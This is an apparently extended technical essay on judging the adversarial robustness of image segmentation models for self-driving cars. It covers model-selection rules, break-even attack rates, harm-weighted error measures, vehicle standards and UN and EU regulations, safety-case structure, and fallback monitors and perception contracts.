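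The assumption of a constant rate is especially doubtful for attacks, because the crash rate depends on how often cars encounter them as well as on how the cars respond. Suppose a car encounters an adversarial poster once per 100 million miles and crashes half the time. Over 270 million miles the expected number of crashes is 1.35, so the chance of no crashes is e^(−1.35), or 26%. The same car would be dangerous if such posters became common.

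Mileage is even less useful for ranking segmentation models. Suppose two fleets differ only in their segmentation model, and one has a serious crash every 100 million miles while the other has one every 50 million. Each fleet would need to drive about 2.4 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, according to the normal approximation for the difference between two counts. Real fleets also differ in their sensors, maps, planners, routes and weather, any of which could account for a difference in crashes. Waymo's 82% describes the whole system, so the same figure could result from unusually robust perception software or from other parts that compensated well for its errors.

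## Using robustness in model selection and in a safety case

Comparing two segmentation models by their crash records would take billions of miles of driving, so an engineer has to choose between them using test scores. The engineer can use a robustness score as a tie-break, as a minimum that every model must reach, or as one term in an estimate of expected loss. These rules can lead to different choices from the same measurements.

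### Tie-breaks, minimums and expected loss

Arnab and colleagues (2018) proposed choosing the most robust model among those that perform comparably. The engineer has to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as comparable. Training the same model several times is one way to set this margin, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs is no reason to prefer either model.

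Even with a sensible margin, the rule can rank models in a cycle. Suppose the margin is one point of mIoU. Models A, B and C score 80.0, 79.2 and 78.4 on clean images, and C is the most robust and A the least. B ties with A on accuracy and wins on robustness, and C beats B in the same way. But A beats C on accuracy because they are 1.6 points apart. The engineer can avoid the cycle by comparing every model with the most accurate one, so that only A and B tie and B wins. The rule still ignores the size of the difference in robustness, so a model just outside the margin loses even if it is far more robust.

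A minimum robustness requirement excludes any model that falls below a set level in a specified test, for example a model that misses more than 1% of nearby pedestrians under a given attack. The level should be based on what errors the rest of the car can tolerate. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1%, the engineer needs to test about 300 independent scenes with no misses. The result holds only for the attack tested, and a model whose gradients are masked can pass a weak attack without being robust. Under the strongest attacks at 8/255, no ordinarily trained model would reach any useful minimum, so the engineer would learn only that the training has to change.

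Expected loss combines everything in one number:

expected loss = Σ P(condition) × P(error, given the condition and the model) × cost of the error

The sum runs over conditions, such as clear weather, fog, a dirty lens or a poster designed to fool the model, and over the kinds of error in each. Unlike the other two rules, this one can trade accuracy against robustness, but it needs the most information. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but there are no comparable records for attacks. The frequency of attacks may also change with the choice of model, because attackers look for systems they can beat.

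An engineer could also combine the rules by setting minimum requirements for failures that no gain in accuracy would justify, using expected loss for conditions with a known frequency, and using the attack score to break ties between the remaining models.

### When adversarial training pays for itself

UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone shows how far the rules can disagree. Croce and colleagues trained it on Pascal VOC both ordinarily and adversarially, with these mIoU scores:

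| Training | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | at most 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 75.2 | 64.9 |

The 0.6 comes from an attack at 1/255, and a larger budget can only lower it.

A tie-break with a margin of one point picks the ordinary model, because the two are not close enough to tie. A minimum of 50 under attack picks the adversarially trained one. For a simple version of expected loss, let p be the share of frames that someone attacks. The average scores are then

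ordinary: 77.2 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p

adversarial: 75.2 × (1 − p) + 64.9 × p

The two models' averages are equal when 2.0 × (1 − p) = 64.3 × p, which gives p = 2.0/66.3, or about 3%. If attackers reach more than about 3% of frames, the adversarially trained model has the higher average.

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. Croce and colleagues give the adversarially trained model's clean score as 75.9 in one table and 75.2 in others, and using the higher figure lowers the break-even point to 2%. Stronger attacks raise it to about 5.5% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained model scores 34.6, and to between 27% and 29% at 12/255, where it scores only 5.5. On ADE20K, a model without useful robustness scored 36.4 clean and 0.0 at 4/255, while the robust one scored 31.7 and 17.2, so attackers would have to reach about 21% of frames for the two models to break even.

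### Why 3% is not a risk estimate

Attacks on three per cent of camera frames would amount to nearly two minutes of attack in every hour of driving. No public record suggests that attacks on cars are anywhere near that common, so a carmaker who relied on this calculation would choose the ordinary model.

The calculation treats all errors alike, however. The two points of mIoU that adversarial training costs on clean images might be blurred edges of sofas, or they might be missed people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model makes a dangerous error in 1.0 of every million normal frames and the adversarially trained model in 1.1. Under attack, they make one in half of all frames and in a tenth of them. The break-even share is now

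0.0000001 / (0.0000001 + 0.4)

or one frame in 4 million, which is one attacked frame in about 37 hours of driving. The threshold is over 100,000 times lower than before, although the models may have exactly the same mIoU as in the first calculation. If adversarial training caused no extra dangerous errors on normal frames, even the rarest attack would favour it.

The engineer should also count encounters with an attack rather than frames, and measure how many encounters end in a crash. A poster that stays in view for two seconds affects 60 frames but is only one encounter.

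An engineer who can give only an upper limit for p could minimise the largest regret, which is the most by which the chosen model could score below the other. In the VOC example, the adversarially trained model scores at most 2.0 points below the ordinary one, when there are no attacks. The ordinary model scores 66.3 × p − 2.0 points below the adversarially trained one when p is at its upper limit. The adversarially trained model therefore has the smaller possible regret if p might exceed 6%. This method doesn't require an estimate of the most likely attack rate, but it still measures harm in mIoU.

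### Measures that weight errors by their effect

The obvious repair is to give each pixel i a weight wᵢ for the harm that an error there could do:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is 1 if the model mislabels pixel i and 0 if it doesn't. The weights could depend on the true class, the wrong label and whether the pixel lies in the car's path. For example, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist is less dangerous than labelling a pedestrian as road.

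Counting pixels still favours people who are close to the camera, since a pedestrian 100 metres away covers about a twenty-fifth as many pixels as one 20 metres away. It makes more sense to count people, and to ask whether the model finds each one in time. The distance the car needs to stop is

v × T + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, T the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this comes to about 23 metres. A useful score would be the share of pedestrians that the model has found by then, with some allowance for the tracker. A model that overlooks someone at 60 metres but finds them at 40 would lose nothing. Sato and Chen's measure for lane detection follows a similar principle, since it scores the car's path and not the lane pixels.

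Hospitals can apply the same idea by counting lesions instead of voxels, or by calculating how an error in the outline would change the radiation dose.

The attack has to target whatever the score measures. Croce and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained UPerNet at 12/255 with one loss designed to lower pixel accuracy and another designed to lower mIoU. Each loss lowered its target metric more than the other loss did. The loss for pixel accuracy left 31.5% accuracy and an mIoU of 10.3, while the loss for mIoU left 36.9% accuracy and an mIoU of 6.7. A standard attack may therefore miss pedestrians that an attack designed to erase them would remove from the segmentation. The loss for mIoU already weights pixels by the rarity of their class, so an engineer could replace those weights with estimates of harm.

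Weights of this kind are judgements about one particular car, so scores from different manufacturers would not be comparable. The weights can also miss dangerous errors. Sadeghi and colleagues found perception errors that scored well but still caused collisions, and a similar search could probably find such errors for any fixed set of weights.

### Speed and memory

A slower model uses up part of the stopping distance. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, the safety rule for an industrial robot near a person has the same form as the one for a car:

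d ≥ v × T + d₀

The distance d to the person must be at least vT + d₀, where v is the greatest closing speed, T is the delay and d₀ is a margin for braking. T must be the worst-case total time to capture the image, run the network and process its output, because an average would hide occasional late outputs. In a car, each additional 100 milliseconds of delay means the model must detect a pedestrian 1.4 metres farther away at 50 km/h, or 3.3 metres farther away at 120 km/h, to be equally safe.

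Adversarial training has the advantage that it adds computation during training but leaves the size and speed of the finished network unchanged. An ensemble or randomised smoothing adds computation for every image.

Memory is a separate limit. The 60 million parameters of UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T take up 240 MB as 32-bit numbers and 60 MB as 8-bit numbers. Intermediate results can take up as much memory as the parameters. The output of a single layer with 256 channels, at a quarter of the width and height of a full Cityscapes image, contains about 34 million numbers, or 134 MB at 32 bits. Engineers often shrink the images or round the numbers to fit the model on a car's computer, and either change can alter the model's robustness.

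### What to test again

A robustness score belongs to one set of weights in one processing pipeline. These changes can make it obsolete:

| Change | Why the old score may not hold | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights change, and the order of models may change with them | All attacks and image damage |
| Compression | Rounding changes the output and can hide gradients | Attacks on the compressed model, and attacks transferred from the original |
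| New camera or scanner | Noise, colour and resolution differ | Accuracy on the new images, then attacks |
| New tracker or planner | The car tolerates different errors | Closed-loop driving |
| New published attack | The old score was only an upper limit | The new attack on the unchanged model |

Replacing hospital equipment can change a model's output even when nobody has attacked the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of an upgraded X-ray machine that presents images differently.

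Testing a new version of a model on attacked images saved from the old version is quick, but it is only a transfer attack. The engineer has to compute new perturbations using the new version's weights.

Carmakers already have to track software versions. UN Regulation 156 requires them to check whether a software update affects an approved system, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles also use an identification number for the relevant software. Carmakers should record that number with each robustness score, because the name of an architecture doesn't identify which version was tested.

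### Vehicle standards

Safety engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards and one UN regulation govern what a carmaker's case has to cover:

| Document | What it requires that bears on a perception model | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Control of hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, with stricter work where the risk is higher | No robustness test against them |
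| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for conditions, such as glare, in which a system without faults still behaves dangerously | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, suitable data, testing and monitoring for AI components | Covers robustness, but sets no attack or score |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its machine learning | Sets no pass mark |
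| UN Regulation 155 (in force since 2021) | A managed process for finding and reducing cybersecurity risks | Absent from its list of threats as adopted |

None of them prescribes a network architecture for perception.

A broken camera cable falls under ISO 26262, a pedestrian missed in fog under ISO 21448, and an altered camera signal under Regulation 155. A printed poster that confuses the model doesn't clearly fall under any of them. Its maker intends harm, so it is hardly an ordinary driving condition, but nobody has broken into the car's electronics. Carmakers often have separate teams for safety and cybersecurity, and one of them has to take responsibility for such attacks. The EU's Joint Research Centre has called for testing procedures that include the specific threats AI introduces.

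### The UN rules of 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle law, lists the regulation as number 185. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected it to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements, but only the older one provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals. The newer one includes the United States and China.

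UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The January draft set the standard as at least the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics.

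A carmaker can therefore use a benchmark score as evidence but can't satisfy these rules with the score alone, since the safety case has to cover the entire driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the version for the newer agreement. That version combines virtual, track and road tests with monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. The summary doesn't mention attack tests or types of network. The guidance on interpreting the rules may add more detail, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts were still revising it in September 2026.

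### EU law and its exception for vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles that drive in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. As adopted, it defines an unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. The hazards it covers include missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. Applicants must supply an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram, which is much less detailed than a description of a network's layers.

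Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against adversarial examples. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, backup and fail-safe plans also count as ways to make a system robust, so a manufacturer need not rely on the network alone.

Article 15 applies to cars only indirectly, because the AI Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws. One of these, in the August 2026 version on EUR-Lex, obliges the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* had predicted that the requirements would reach carmakers this way. This duty leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom and doesn't by itself oblige a carmaker to run any particular attack.

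It also concerns only AI systems that are safety components. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restricts this term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, and systems meant solely for convenience or automation don't count. A segmentation model that finds pedestrians so that the car can avoid them presumably qualifies, but a carmaker might argue that a model that only keeps the car centred in its lane for comfort doesn't.

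The same law extended the compliance deadline for AI medical devices by 12 months, to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument, which explains why the evidence is enough. This fragment deals with small perturbations of the camera image, and each claim partly supports the one above it:

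| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car hits pedestrians no more often than a competent and careful driver would | The case covers every known hazard, and claim 2 covers missed pedestrians | Results for the whole vehicle, monitoring on the road |
| 2. The car detects every pedestrian in its path in time to stop | Claim 3 covers perturbations; other claims cover fog, glare, posters and faults | Closed-loop tests in each condition |
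| 3. No perturbation within the budget hides a pedestrian for long enough to prevent a stop | The model rarely misses a pedestrian in an attacked frame, and the tracker covers short gaps | Attacks on video, with the tracker running |
| 4. The model still labels pedestrians in attacked frames | It resists the strongest known attacks | A benchmark score, such as 64.9 mIoU at 4/255 |

The benchmark score enters at the bottom and supports even claim 4 only partly. Several links are missing:

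- The score averages over 21 classes, so it doesn't show how many people the model lost.
- It comes from internet photographs. The engineer has to repeat the attack on images from the car's own camera.
- A stronger attack might lower it, and no published certificate covers perturbations this large.
- It treats each image separately. Claim 3 concerns how long a pedestrian stays hidden, so it needs tests on video.
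- Somebody has to justify the budget of 4/255.
- The car may run a compressed or updated version of the model.

An assessor needs evidence about the trained model in the car, so the safety argument leaves out the architecture. The architecture may still explain why a model scored well.

### Fallback controllers and monitors

The alternative to making perception more reliable is to assume that it will fail and limit the consequences. The Simplex architecture, an old design for this, has a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple controller that they can analyse, and a monitor that switches between them.

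Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for controllers based on neural networks. The networks run in one isolated part of the computer. The monitor and the simple controller run in another, which also handles the sensors and motors, so an intruder who takes over the networks' operating system doesn't gain direct control of the machine. The monitor can also switch controllers when a network's output arrives too late. This can happen because the usual software for running networks is designed for good average speed, and its delays vary more when several networks share a processor.

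The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. In an experiment with a balancing pendulum, the researchers calculated the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is certain to regain balance, and the monitor kept the pendulum within that set. For a small rover with a camera and lidar, they set limits such as a minimum distance to obstacles. In both experiments, switching to the simple controller prevented failures that the learned controller would have caused. Similarly, a car at 50 km/h would have to start braking at least 23 metres before an obstacle, minus any distance saved by a faster reaction.

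A monitor that relies on the segmentation map will miss any pedestrian the map leaves out, so it needs another source of information, such as lidar. Nesti and colleagues suggested that a monitor could also check the network for signs of uncertainty or unfamiliar input, but they left this for future work. Segmentation models' confidence is least reliable in bad weather, which would limit this approach.

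False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If a monitor gives one false alarm in every 100,000 frames, a car processing 30 frames a second will brake or hand over control for no reason about once every 56 minutes. An attacker could also trigger the fallback, much as the road patterns that Wong and colleagues tested made simulated cars stop. Stopping is still the usual fallback. China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, requires a car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if its driver fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

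### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how wrong the perception software may be in each situation. Formally it is a function M that gives, for every true state x of the car, the set of outputs the software may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the software's actual output always lies within M(x), in every environment that the contract covers.
- Correctness: whichever output from M(x) the controller receives, it keeps the car within a safe set of states.

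For lane keeping, a contract might allow the perception software's estimate of the car's position to be off by up to 20 centimetres. The engineer then has to prove that the controller keeps the car in its lane despite any such error, and test whether the software's error ever exceeds that limit.

The car's true state is unknown while it is driving, so it can't look up M(x). In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore invert the contract. For each output, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, then pass the most dangerous of these to the controller. If the vehicle ahead might be anywhere from 12 to 18 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 12 metres away.

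The method was tested in 54 simulated drives, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. One network detected the vehicle ahead, and a segmentation network found the lane lines. With perfect perception, all 54 drives were safe. With the real networks, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those drives took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

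In the remaining 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set at some point, so the guarantee no longer applied. The proof assumes that the set always contains the true state, but on separate test data it did so only 91.2% of the time. The steering controller also made a large difference, which comparing segmentation models alone would not have shown. In bad weather, with the same perception networks, the correction rescued all 15 drives with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

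The drives involved fog and rain but no attacks, and an attacker would search for the images that make the model violate the contract. Still, the contract is a better target for the engineer than a general mIoU because it specifies which errors the car can tolerate. Robustness tests can then measure how often an attack makes the output violate the contract.

### Robust models or better safeguards

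Safeguards protect against more kinds of failure than adversarial training does. A lidar check that stops the car before an obstacle works whether the segmentation model failed because of a perturbation, a poster, low sun or a programming error. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, and it often lowers accuracy on clean images. Since nobody knows how often attacks will happen, money spent on a general safeguard is less likely to be wasted.

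A model's robustness matters even when the system has safeguards, because safeguards often share the model's weaknesses. Suppose perception fails dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the safeguard misses 1% of these failures. If the two fail independently, the car fails in 1 encounter out of 100,000. But suppose a tenth of the perception failures also disable the safeguard, because both depend on the same camera. The safeguard then misses those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in all, and the car fails in about 1 encounter out of 9,200. Improving the safeguard's software hardly helps, since even perfect software would still miss 10%. Halving perception failures would halve the risk, and a separate sensor that removed the common cause would cut it by a factor of about 11.

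A more reliable model also triggers the fallback less often, which spares passengers needless stops and lets the engineer make the monitor more sensitive.

For a carmaker with a limited budget, an independent sensor and a well-tested fallback therefore look like the better first investment. Adversarial training comes next if it doesn't increase dangerous errors on normal images, because it doesn't make the model slower to run. Changing the architecture to gain a few points under attack is harder to justify, since it means repeating most of the tests for a gain that retraining could reverse. A hospital has fewer technical safeguards and relies mainly on a clinician's review, so the model's own reliability matters more there.
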